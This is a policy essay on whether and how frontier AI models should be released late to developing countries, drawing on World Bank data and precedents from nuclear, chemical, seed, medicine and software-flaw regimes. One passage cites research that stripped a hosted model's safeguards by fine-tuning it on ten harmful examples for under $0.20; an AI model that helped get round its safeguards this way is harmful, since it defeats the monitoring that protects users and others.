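In a randomised trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers who used a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more and sought care for themselves and their children more often. In Bangladesh, AI imaging allowed nearly 40% more patients to be screened each day for a complication of diabetes. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some smallholders to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560 each. Both farm figures are maximums, so a typical farmer probably gained less.

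An AI assistant on WhatsApp advised small-business owners in Kenya on stock, customers and marketing, but it helped only those whose businesses were already doing well. These owners were better at choosing which advice to follow and at acting on it.

The World Bank picked many of these cases to illustrate what AI can do, so they are not a fair sample. Better knowledge and more clinic visits also do not show that mothers and babies are healthier. Only 0.2% of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Some tools have also done badly. One in Nigeria recommended too many laboratory tests because its training data came from high-income countries. In Bangladesh, a system using mobile phone data was worse than older methods at identifying poor households for cash payments.

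### Did the benefits need the newest model?

The studies in Ghana and Kenya date from 2024, two years before Mythos. Nuru, a phone app that diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers, dates from 2020 and works offline. World Bank staff looked at 1,640 contracts for back-office AI in the governments of low- and lower-middle-income countries and found that these governments rely overwhelmingly on predictive AI, which forecasts events or assigns scores instead of writing text. The late arrival of a new chatbot would hardly affect them. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says in the bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that developing countries don't need large models to benefit.

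However, it takes a school year to test an AI tutor, and longer to analyse and publish the results. By then, developers have nearly always replaced the model, so the study can't show what the newest one would have added. A better model might have helped the weaker Kenyan business owners choose among the suggestions, but it might also have given them more good ideas that they couldn't afford to carry out. Researchers could measure the difference by randomly giving some clinics or schools the newest model and others the previous one.

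Until somebody runs that experiment, the best estimate of what a country loses by waiting is the added benefit of the new model over the one people already have, not the whole value of AI. In the most optimistic scenario in the World Bank's report, AI raises developing countries' potential growth in the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year. For an economy of $100 billion, that extra 0.8 percentage points is worth $800 million in the first year. A country would lose all of that if it had no AI, but only part of it if it still had last spring's model.

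### What holds back the use of AI?

ChatGPT shows that releasing a product almost everywhere doesn't lead to equal use. OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and within six months middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic. Yet by April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries, according to the World Bank. These are shares of internet users, so the gap between whole populations is wider. The upper-middle-income figure may understate overall AI use, because OpenAI doesn't serve China, where people use domestic chatbots.

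Microsoft's newer estimates cover all generative AI tools. In early 2026, 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in developed countries used one, compared with 15.4% in developing countries, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). The gap had grown by 1.5 percentage points since the second half of 2025. Microsoft blames unequal access to the internet, electricity and basic digital skills.

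The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that 2.2 billion people are still offline. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools have no regular electricity and 68% have no consistent internet. Nearly nine in ten of the region's 10-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text, so most of them couldn't use a chatbot that answers in writing.

Businesses that don't adopt AI mostly lack information and money. Even after a release, many users can't afford a model until it is no longer new. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

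An invented example compares a delay with these other obstacles. The country of Corvia has 1,000 clinics, but only 300 have reliable power, an internet connection and trained staff. The model those 300 already use saves each of them 10 hours of work a month, and a new one would save 12. Corvia therefore loses 300 × 2 = 600 hours for each month it waits. If the government connected 60 more clinics and trained their staff, the old model would save 60 × 10 = 600 hours a month there, which would make up for the delay.

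Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* recommends that organisations funding AI projects pay for AI tools together with the local infrastructure and staff that make the tools usable. Kapur and Rosenberg, in *Closing the Adoption Gap*, think that the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it matters more than the newest abilities.

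This reasoning is weaker for people who are already connected. On average, about a fifth of firms with 5 to 19 employees in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand use AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. A six-month delay would make almost no difference to a village school without electricity, but it could hurt a software company in Lagos with good internet access, skilled staff and American competitors. If those competitors get a much better programming model six months earlier, the company could permanently lose customers.

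### Access that can end in days

A company or ministry that builds its work around a hosted model also needs continued access to it. During the shutdown of June 2026, businesses that relied on Fable 5 in their daily operations had to stop in the middle of tasks, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Late access and withdrawn access are different problems, but both arise because somebody abroad decides who may use the model and when.

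Even the possibility of losing access can be expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, which was enough to persuade its European allies to pay for their own system, Galileo. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives.

Almost no country could do the same for frontier AI. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and on that trend a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts, while the British supercomputer Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it still depends on American chips and had to accept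 US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

Older AI abilities quickly become cheaper to reproduce because better training methods halve the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million in 2026. A determined government can therefore build last year's model, but it will still be behind countries that have this year's.

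Woodward and Rogoyski think most governments should instead pay for things that give them control over how they use AI:

| What the country controls | What it needs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | Machines at home for open-weight or licensed models, mainly for government and critical services | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and rules | Control of national data and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for laws and institutions |
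| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and skills | People who can evaluate, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

These are rough estimates from a draft that has not been peer reviewed, and the rows depend on one another. For example, a model adapted to Swahili is of little use without machines to run it. The developer of the Chinese model Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised chips. At $25,000 each, the price implied by the earlier estimate for Llama 3.1, they would cost $1.6 million, not including servers and electricity.

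Tens of millions of dollars is a small sum for France but a large one for Sierra Leone. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, warns that public debt leaves many governments little room for expensive AI programmes. He sees more promise in better governance and conditions that let businesses use existing AI. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that neighbouring countries could also share machines.

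Local machines don't end a country's dependence on others, because the chips still come from abroad. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. But a country that has stored an open-weight model on its own machines can keep running it whatever happens abroad. It could still use the model to sort security alerts and review code during a shutdown, though it would lack the best tools for cyber defence.

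Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries that produce frontier models, to keep an open-weight model in reserve, and to practise switching to it regularly. Since the United States and China produce the leading models, following this advice fully would usually mean using one American and one Chinese supplier. Some of the switching that worries supporters of restrictions is therefore a sensible precaution for the country doing it.

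### Do restrictions push people towards less safe models?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can hide dangerous uses of AI instead of preventing them. If people can't use a hosted model that its developer monitors, some will use forbidden tools in secret, and others will choose providers outside Western regulation. The amount of misuse may hardly change, but the misuse becomes harder to notice.

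Gomes supports this with evidence from 2024 and 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. People evidently get around rules when they want a product badly enough. But the employees were breaking their own employers' rules and the smugglers were evading a standing export control, so neither example is evidence of what people do when they expect to get a product in three months.

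The shutdown of June 2026 was closer to a test of what a country loses by waiting. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe a scramble for alternative suppliers. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, on behalf of 179 founders and companies, urged the US government to preserve access to open-weight models from around the world. It cited a survey of founders backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, in which nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their work on such models.

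This is weak evidence that the shutdown made people switch. The association was responding to reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, and the companies in the survey may have been using open models long before June. The companies also ran these models mostly through American providers or on their own machines. Better evidence would be monthly usage figures for Claude and its open-weight rivals in the affected countries before and after 12 June.

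The danger of switching depends on who switches and to what. If a Kenyan business moves to a chatbot hosted in China, the Chinese company can still watch for misuse. If the business instead downloads a model's weights and runs the model itself, nobody outside the business can. This matters much more when the model answers patients' questions about medicines than when it translates invoices.

Hosted models can be unsafe too. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. That model is old, but hosted services that offer fine-tuning still need good monitoring.

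A short delay need not cause much switching away from monitored services, partly because a country waiting for a developer's newest model can usually keep using the previous one. Gomes worries about severe restrictions that leave people with no supervised alternative, and expects more people to stay with monitored services if they can still use one.

The previous model may also be as good as anything people could switch to. If open-weight models are four months behind the best closed ones, a closed model released four months ago is roughly level with today's best open-weight model, so a customer who wants higher quality gains nothing by switching in the first weeks of a delay. After several more months, newer open-weight models will have overtaken the old hosted one, and switching becomes more attractive.

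This reply doesn't cover users who leave the developer's model for other reasons. An open-weight model may be much cheaper, or a bank may no longer trust a supplier that once suddenly withdrew its service. The developer can reduce that distrust by announcing a release date, keeping to it and promising not to withdraw the older model in the meantime.

### Limits that have nothing to do with safety

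Delays can also continue after the safety concern is gone. In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects access to the best models to become scarce and selective, and several of his reasons would apply even to a perfectly safe model.

One reason developers may limit access is distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one. Leicht thinks developers can't recover their costs if competitors copy each model within six months. Developers may therefore demand more proof of identity, offer new customers less access, or avoid countries where they expect copying. An honest company in such a country would have to wait because others there might copy the model.

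Computing power is also scarce. A software company can sell another copy of a word processor at almost no cost, but every answer from a frontier model uses expensive chips. If a developer has capacity for only 10,000 more business customers, it will prefer those who pay the most and cause the least legal work. A small or poor country therefore has little bargaining power as a customer. Leicht adds that the US government might favour American firms when chips are scarce, or use access to AI as leverage in trade disputes.

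Some of what Leicht predicted has happened. OpenAI started Dots on its expensive Pro plan partly because they need so much computing power, and American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones did. But Leicht also expected frontier abilities to keep getting more expensive, so that a second Mythos would cost more than the first. In November, Anthropic charged less than a third as much per input token for Mythos 5.2 as it had for Mythos Preview in April. The price of a whole task may have fallen by less if the newer model uses more tokens, but the lower token price still counts against his forecast.

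His argument matters when a developer has asked a country to wait for the country's own protection. A developer that is also short of chips has a reason to let the wait continue after the country is ready, and may not admit this even to itself.

### How the costs grow with the delay

The benefit a country loses by waiting can grow faster than the delay. Suppose a new model comes out every four months and would save each of Corvia's 300 equipped clinics 2 more hours a month than the model before it, but Corvia has to keep using its old one.

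| Months of waiting | Hours lost per clinic each month | Hours lost by 300 clinics in four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 2 | 2,400 |
| 5 to 8 | 4 | 4,800 |
| 9 to 12 | 6 | 7,200 |

The loss over the year is 14,400 hours, six times the loss in the first four months. If Corvia instead received every model four months late, it would always be one model behind and would lose 7,200 hours, half as many, but it would lose them every year. Either loss would double if Corvia equipped another 300 clinics, so a delay loses more hours as a country gets better at using AI.

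The harm from relying on a model depends less on the length of a delay than on how much warning people get. A hospital can plan for a model that will arrive in six months, but not for one that is withdrawn on an hour and a half's notice, even if it returns within three weeks. Keeping a reserve model ready costs much the same whether the next shutdown lasts a week or a year. Repeated delays raise this cost indirectly, because each one gives governments another reason to spend money on alternatives.

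Switching to other models should be rare at first and become more common once open-weight models overtake the older hosted one, probably after four to eight months. Some of that switching will be permanent. By then a health ministry, for example, may have bought its own machines, trained its staff and adapted an open-weight model to its patient records, and it is unlikely to abandon this system when the developer opens its service.

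## Who should decide when a country gets a powerful technology?

A supplier has good grounds for refusing to sell a technology that would endanger other countries. It has weaker grounds for refusing in order to protect the buyer, because the buyer's government can fairly reply that the risk is its own to judge. Arguments about delaying AI models often mix up these two reasons. Governments and companies have faced the same problem with reactors, pesticides, genetically modified crops, medicines and software flaws. Depending on the technology, they left the decision to the seller, the receiving country, a shared assessor or whoever made the discovery.

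### The supplier decides: nuclear exports

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries began meeting the next year, and by 1977 an informal group of 15 had agreed on common rules, according to *Guidelines for nuclear transfers, the Nuclear Suppliers' Group* (2010). The moral case for such rules is that sellers are responsible for harm they can foresee. A seller who supplies a product knowing that it will probably help somebody build a bomb shares the blame, even if a competitor would have made the same sale.

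The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?* calls the rules conditions of supply. Suppose Corvia, the invented country from earlier sections, wants to buy a reactor from Arden:

1. Arden's export office checks whether the reactor is on the "trigger list" of items to which the conditions apply.
2. Corvia's government formally promises not to use the reactor for any nuclear explosive and to guard its nuclear material against theft.
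3. Corvia brings into force an agreement that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear material, including material from other suppliers. The group has made this a general condition since 1992.
4. Corvia agrees to get Arden's consent before passing the equipment on to anyone else.
5. Arden issues the licence, and the inspectors keep coming after delivery.

The guidelines in IAEA (2007) encourage suppliers of material that could go into a weapon to seek a say in how the buyer reprocesses, stores and resells the material. Under a stricter rule in place since 2011, suppliers should sell plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium only to countries that fully comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have comprehensive inspections in force (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies*,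 2011).

Corvia can read these conditions before it applies, and the inspectors who check its compliance don't work for Arden. But the conditions mostly concern diversion, as the American controls on AI did, and meeting them does little to show whether Corvia could cope with an accident.

A common objection to supplier control is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it restricts people for their own good without their agreement. This mostly doesn't apply to nuclear exporters, because a Corvian bomb would threaten Corvia's neighbours. It applies more strongly to a developer that withholds a model to protect Corvians from fraud. The developer can reply that fraud victims never chose the risk, so it is protecting some Corvians from others. But that is a job for Corvia's police and parliament, and nobody in Corvia appointed the developer to do it.

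The company's reply is much stronger when the government itself is the danger. A regime that wants a model to identify dissidents can't consent on the dissidents' behalf, and a developer may refuse to help it. This justifies denying the model to the secret police, but not to other users in the country, such as a maternity clinic.

The other objection is that supplier control permanently divides the world into suppliers and everyone else. The principles in the IAEA's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2006) mainly cover sales to countries without nuclear weapons, and several of the governments that wrote them have nuclear weapons themselves. In 2008 the group exempted India from the requirement for full inspections, although India had never joined the treaty and the group had been formed in response to India's nuclear test. Countries can join the suppliers, and the IAEA's *Communication Received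 from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011) lists Argentina, Brazil and China as members. But all three already had substantial nuclear industries when they joined, so their example gives Corvia little reassurance.

Inspectors can enforce nuclear rules because nuclear fuel is scarce and they can count it, but they couldn't count the copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can make for almost nothing. American controls on encryption in the 1990s are a closer comparison. According to the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled*, US companies sold foreigners deliberately weakened security products or left foreign markets. The controls collapsed because open-source alternatives made them hard to enforce, European countries acted together, and customers wanted the stronger products. African countries benefited but had little part in ending the controls.

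A hosted model gives the supplier more control than a reactor does, because a developer can end Corvia's access in an afternoon, while Arden can't easily take back a reactor. The developer therefore has less need for guarantees in advance, but Corvia has good reason to ask for guarantees of its own.

Supplier control also depends on agreement among the main suppliers. Nuclear exporters have largely maintained such an agreement since the early 1990s, but American and Chinese AI developers have none. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, so an American refusal to supply an ability may not keep it out of Corvia for long.

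### The receiving country decides: hazardous chemicals

Countries without the means to monitor hazardous chemicals are particularly vulnerable, according to the introduction to the FAO's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure* (2005). Supporters of delayed AI release start from a similar premise. But the convention's members decided to give those countries information and the right to refuse imports, instead of asking exporters to judge which countries were ready. The moral case for this approach is that the people who will live with a risk should decide, through their government, whether to accept it.

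The procedure has four main steps:

1. A government that bans or severely restricts a chemical reports this to the convention's secretariat within 90 days.
2. Once the secretariat has valid reports from two regions of the world, a committee of government experts reviews the chemical. The conference of member countries then decides whether to list it.
3. Each member receives a guidance document and has nine months to accept future imports, refuse them, or accept them on conditions. A government that isn't ready can give an interim answer or ask for help in evaluating the chemical.
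4. The secretariat circulates the answers every six months, and exporting governments have another six months to make their companies comply.

A government that doesn't answer still gets some protection. For a year, exporters may ship the chemical there only if the country has already registered or used it, or if they ask the government directly and it agrees. The government should reply to such a request within 60 days.

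Members can't easily use the procedure to protect their own industries. A government that refuses imports of a listed chemical must refuse them from every country and stop its own factories from making the chemical for the home market. A similar rule for AI would stop Corvia from rejecting an American model as dangerous while licensing a local one with the same abilities.

The convention also covers harm that appears only in poorer countries. A developing country can propose listing a pesticide that causes severe problems under local conditions, such as when farmers work without gloves or masks, and can use outside experts to prepare the case. An equivalent for AI would let Kenya report that a model's safeguards fail in Kiswahili, even if they work well in English.

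In practice, the convention's members often fail to agree on listing a chemical, so the process stalls before any importing country can decide. Listing doesn't ban a chemical, as Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency* (2025) points out, but a single member can block a listing. The expert committee first recommended listing chrysotile asbestos in 2006. Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances* reports that Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India and Syria blocked the listing at one conference. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) records that members agree chrysotile and the weedkiller paraquat meet all the criteria but still haven't listed them.

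In 2023 some members proposed a separate list for such chemicals, which would apply only to countries that accepted it, but the proposal narrowly missed the required three-quarters majority. Members also did not adopt compliance procedures until 2019, 15 years after the convention came into force, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Text of the Convention*. Still, the convention has 167 members, and its list has grown from 27 chemicals to 56. The convention is slow and gives exporters too much influence, but it works for many chemicals.

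### Can a country consent to something it can't assess?

A government can't give informed consent if it doesn't understand the risk, and many governments have few people who can study a new chemical. At a recent meeting, the convention's expert committee considered 35 national bans or restrictions and three proposals about especially hazardous pesticides. IISD's *CRC 21 Advances Work on Pesticides Amid Evolving HHPs Governance Landscape* reports that all three proposals and many of the bans didn't meet the criteria. Many governments hadn't evaluated the risk under their own conditions of use and had instead used methods that suited their laws and the information they had.

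Those bans can still protect people at home, but they don't count towards an international listing. A system that requires a full risk evaluation from every country may therefore favour the countries that need its help least.

The risks of AI are also hard to describe correctly. In News Ghana's *IMANI's Simons warns AI misunderstanding risks flawed regulation*, Bright Simons of the think tank IMANI Africa argues that people misread Mythos as a sudden leap in intelligence. He thinks its real strength was operating many software tools by itself over long tasks. If he is right, a ministry preparing for a superhuman adviser may neglect the passwords and permissions that limit what an automated intruder can reach.

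A government's lack of capacity is a reason to help it assess a product before it decides. It isn't enough to justify letting the exporter decide instead, because an exporter that understands the product may still know little about the country. The Rotterdam Convention requires exporting governments to advise importing ones on request and to help them manage chemicals safely.

### Time limits and Zambia's maize

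The Cartagena Protocol, in force since 2003, gives countries a similar right over living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seed. Before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment, the exporter must notify the receiving government and supply information about the risks. The government has 90 days to acknowledge the notice. Within 270 days of receiving it, the government should approve the import, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. A government's failure to respond by either deadline doesn't count as consent.

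The receiving government can also require the exporter to carry out the risk assessment and pay for it. This partly solves the capacity problem, but someone in the ministry still has to judge whether the assessment is sound. The Cartagena Protocol is also weaker because the United States, Canada and Argentina, three of the largest growers of genetically modified crops, never joined. Countries that import from them have to rely more on their own laws.

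The moral difficulty was clear in southern Africa in 2002, a year before the protocol took effect. Millions of people were short of food, and much of the maize that the United States offered was genetically modified. Zambia refused it, even after sending its own scientists abroad to study the question. Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique accepted maize on condition that it was milled first, so that farmers couldn't plant it.

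The decision was for Zambia's government to make, even though people who think modified maize is safe to eat will see it as a terrible mistake. The government had to answer to the Zambians who went hungry. The neighbouring countries' condition is a useful precedent for AI. They accepted the maize only in a form that couldn't reproduce, much as a country today might accept a hosted model with filters but not want its weights in circulation.

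The comparison is weaker at the border because customs officers can stop a shipment of pesticide or seed, but not the use of AI over the internet. A Corvian can reach a forbidden AI service through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, and a thief in Belmar can use the model against a Corvian bank.

### A shared assessor: medicines

A country that can't test a drug itself can rely on another body's assessment. The World Health Organization (WHO) started its prequalification programme for medicines in 2001, mainly so that UN agencies could buy HIV drugs of reliable quality. A manufacturer sends WHO its evidence on quality, safety and effectiveness. Specialists, many of them from national regulators, review the evidence, and inspectors visit the factory. If the product passes, WHO adds it to a public list that international buyers use, and can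 remove it if standards slip.

Each country still decides whether to approve the medicine. Under a WHO procedure for faster approval, the manufacturer allows WHO to share its full assessment confidentially with the national regulator, which aims to decide within 90 days and can still refuse. This is regulatory reliance, in which one regulator bases its decision on another's assessment. The moral case for it is that it spares poor countries a long wait and repeated work without taking the decision away from them.

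Otherwise, the wait can be long. In 2016 Vincent Ahonkhai and colleagues at the Gates Foundation estimated that four to seven years typically passed between a product's first submission to a regulator, usually in a rich country, and its approval in sub-Saharan Africa. The wait was much shorter for lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection. American regulators approved it in June 2025, WHO prequalified it in October, and the first doses reached Zambia and Eswatini in November, five months after the American approval. Reliance only partly explains this speed, because donors had arranged to buy the drug and its maker had begun preparing early for African countries.

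A quick assessment doesn't guarantee supply either. WHO listed the Oxford–AstraZeneca covid-19 vaccine for emergency use on 15 February 2021, six weeks after Britain first used it, and Ghana received a shipment through the COVAX programme nine days later. Yet by the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any vaccine against covid, largely because richer countries had bought most of the early supply. Corvia could face a similar wait if a developer were short of chips, even after every assessor had approved the developer's model.

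The main objection to a shared assessor is that its findings may not apply to a particular country. A pill's ingredients are the same in Accra and Geneva, so a single laboratory test is useful everywhere. Tests of an AI system's hacking ability are also useful everywhere, but tests for fraud in a local language are not. Governments that rely on others' assessments for too long may also never train people to do their own.

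AI models also change much faster than medicines. A manufacturer has to make the same tablet that WHO assessed, whereas a developer can replace a model every few months and adjust its filters in between. A test passed in June is therefore weak evidence about the version that Corvians use in September. An AI assessor would need to retest after important changes, and would need access that neither the developer nor its government could suddenly withdraw. British testers of Mythos 5.1 apparently lost their access in this way.

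### The discoverer decides: software flaws

People who find software flaws already choose whom to warn first. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the software's maintainer and keeps it secret while the maintainer checks the report and writes a fix. If many companies use the faulty code, a coordinator may help them prepare together. The finder publishes the flaw once a fix is ready or an agreed period, often 90 days, has passed.

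The moral case for telling some people about a software flaw before others is that publishing too early would help attackers, and that the people who can write the fix need to know before those who can only install it. Someone who finds a flaw in Windows should tell Microsoft before telling a ministry in Corvia. The objection is that the discoverer's choices can leave others exposed without their knowledge, and those affected have nobody to appeal to.

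This happened with Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that affected most modern computer processors. A researcher at Google reported them to Intel and other chip makers in June 2017. Intel worked on repairs with a small group of large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but didn't warn the US government's computer emergency team. American officials learned of the flaws when they became public in January 2018. Senators complained that Chinese companies had known first, and the leader of OpenBSD, a free operating system, complained that only the biggest companies had been warned.

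Intel told Congress that it had no sign of anyone using the flaws in an attack. Warning large customers first made some practical sense, since they could test repairs on computers that many other people relied on. But it also gave them a commercial advantage over smaller competitors, which had to catch up in January.

In 2021, a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs, and told its maintainers. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry. If every government insists on hearing first, anyone who finds a flaw will have to tell dozens of governments, and one of them may use it for spying before a fix exists.

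Project Glasswing resembles coordinated disclosure more than the other precedents, because most of its first partners could repair widely used software. Some outsiders could at least get a warning. According to News Ghana, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and a member of the international Financial Stability Board, asked Anthropic to brief financial regulators about Mythos. A small country's central bank is much less likely to get such a briefing.

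Restricting an AI model that finds software flaws differs from keeping a single flaw secret until a fix is available. The secret soon loses its value as computers install the fix, but the model can keep finding new flaws. Its developer can therefore always give a reason for keeping it restricted, so any deadline for wider access has to come from a promise or a rule.

### Which procedures are fast enough?

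Most of these procedures suit products that change much more slowly than AI, where open-weight models catch up in roughly four to eight months.

| Procedure | Time allowed | Would it finish within four to eight months? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear supply conditions | No common deadline | Depends on the supplier |
| Rotterdam Convention | Nine months to answer, after listing | No |
| Cartagena Protocol | 270 days, with possible extensions | Probably not |
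| WHO-assisted approval | 90 days, after WHO's own assessment | Yes, if the shared assessment starts early |
| Coordinated disclosure | Often 90 days | Yes |

The nine months in the Rotterdam procedure start only after listing. Before that, a government has up to three months to report its ban, and the secretariat has up to six months to check the report. The three limits add up to 18 months, not counting the committee's review or the wait for a conference that usually meets every two years. By then, Corvians might be deciding whether to accept an ability that anyone could have downloaded a year earlier.

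An AI version would need to assess broad abilities in advance. For example, Corvia could set the conditions now for accepting any hosted model that can break into a corporate network, then apply them when one arrives. The shared assessor would then only have to establish whether a new model fits that description.

### Private gatekeepers in 2026

People in the Democratic Republic of Congo had no such procedure. Until September 2026, anyone there who opened Claude saw a notice that it wasn't available in the region, though people in many other countries could use the same ordinary product. Some Congolese used VPNs to get around this. The digital economy ministry then announced that Claude had become officially available after the ministry contacted Anthropic. Mbaya (2026), in *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party*, notes that neither the ministry nor Anthropic explained what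 had changed.

Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as local law or difficulty taking payments, but a Congolese official who wanted to meet its conditions couldn't have known what they were. The nuclear exporters published their conditions, even though their technology could be used to make bombs.

Such a country lacks more than permission. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) connects access to models like Mythos with institutional capacity. Bulelani Jili develops this point in *Building AI on African terms* (African Business, 2026), where he warns that data centres on African soil may reproduce dependence if foreign firms finance, own or run them. He wants African institutions to influence standards, infrastructure and the more valuable parts of the industry. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jani, 2026), an Oxford essay that apparently misspells Jili's name, draws on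 research in Kenya to argue that pursuing digital sovereignty can sometimes deepen dependence.

This argument is a problem for both sides of the debate about delay, because neither immediate release nor delay gives Corvia people who can judge a model. If Corvia received Mythos tomorrow but had nobody to test it or negotiate its terms, Corvians would depend on Anthropic more than before. If Anthropic made them wait, they would be just as dependent and would have weaker tools.

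Even the EU, which has far more legal power, faces a version of this problem. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) distinguishes the authority to make rules for a technology from control of the capabilities that make it powerful. The EU could fine Anthropic under its own laws, but it had to negotiate for months before its cybersecurity agency could use Mythos.

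In Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, the Indonesian analyst Tuhu Nugraha criticizes two inequalities. Poorer countries get less warning and less time to prepare, and they have little say in what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable. Early warnings would reduce only the first inequality. If Anthropic decides that an attack matters when it could affect 100 million people, telling Kenya about that threshold in advance doesn't make the threshold fairer to Kenya. Nugraha wants governments in the global South to share warnings and bargain together.

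Other critics object to companies having this power at all. The Indian Express' *iMessage from Claude Mythos* complains that a private corporation built on public infrastructure now decides who may use a model that can find weaknesses in systems the whole world needs. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, ask why decisions about release should rest mainly with companies that stand to gain from moving first. That objection is usually about releasing too early, but the same commercial interest could also distort the order of release, since a company may serve its best customers first.

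Governments can also control access out of self-interest. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that people should judge access restrictions by their effect on democratic accountability and the concentration of power, as well as on technical grounds. Moving the decision from Anthropic to the US government would make it more accountable to Americans, but hardly more accountable to Congolese people. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September also added little public control. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

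### The developers' reply

Anthropic defends Glasswing by arguing that important software needed repairs before similar models spread. A committee of governments might have spent the months available for those repairs disagreeing over who should be a member.

The defence is convincing for the first few weeks, when someone had to choose quickly and Anthropic knew more about the model than anyone else. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were sensible choices under almost any fair procedure. But the need for speed doesn't explain why Anthropic kept most of the partners' names secret months later, or why it never published how it estimated the harm from an attack. It also doesn't explain the silence about Claude in the Congo, where there was no emergency.

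Sam Altman's objection to the government picking OpenAI's customers also applies to OpenAI picking them. Government officials and a company's sales department may both favour their friends. A foreign hospital that is refused access has little reason to care whether the government or the company refused it, unless one of them has to give reasons and hear an appeal.

Receiving countries have some power to make developers publish their reasons for serving some countries late. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Brazil, Japan and South Africa make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. These countries could make publishing those reasons another condition. The threat of losing access to their markets would work best for a product that developers badly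 want to sell, and less well for Mythos, which Anthropic was keeping from most customers anyway.

### Dividing the decision

The precedents support having different parties decide for different risks. If a model could help someone make a contagious pathogen, Corvia's consent isn't enough, because people in Belmar could die too. The supplier should be able to refuse, on published conditions that apply to every country. If the danger is that Corvians will get bad medical advice or lose money to local fraudsters, the decision belongs to Corvia's government, and the supplier owes it honest information and some help assessing it.

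Many models carry both kinds of risk, so it matters whether the developer can separate them with filters. Fable and Mythos show that this is partly possible. Corvia's government could then decide when its people get the filtered model, while the supplier keeps control of the abilities that threaten other countries.

The parties also need to agree on what happens if Corvia doesn't answer. Under the chemical and seed rules, silence generally keeps a new product out. That makes sense for a pesticide, which does its damage where people spray it. With a filtered AI model, the same default could make Corvians wait just because an overworked ministry had missed a letter, and much of the danger would still reach them from abroad. A better default would let the filtered version in after a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, and keep the unfiltered one out until the government agrees. A government that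 wanted a longer delay would have to ask for it, and could explain its reasons to the people who had to wait.

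## Which international arrangements could set the order of release?

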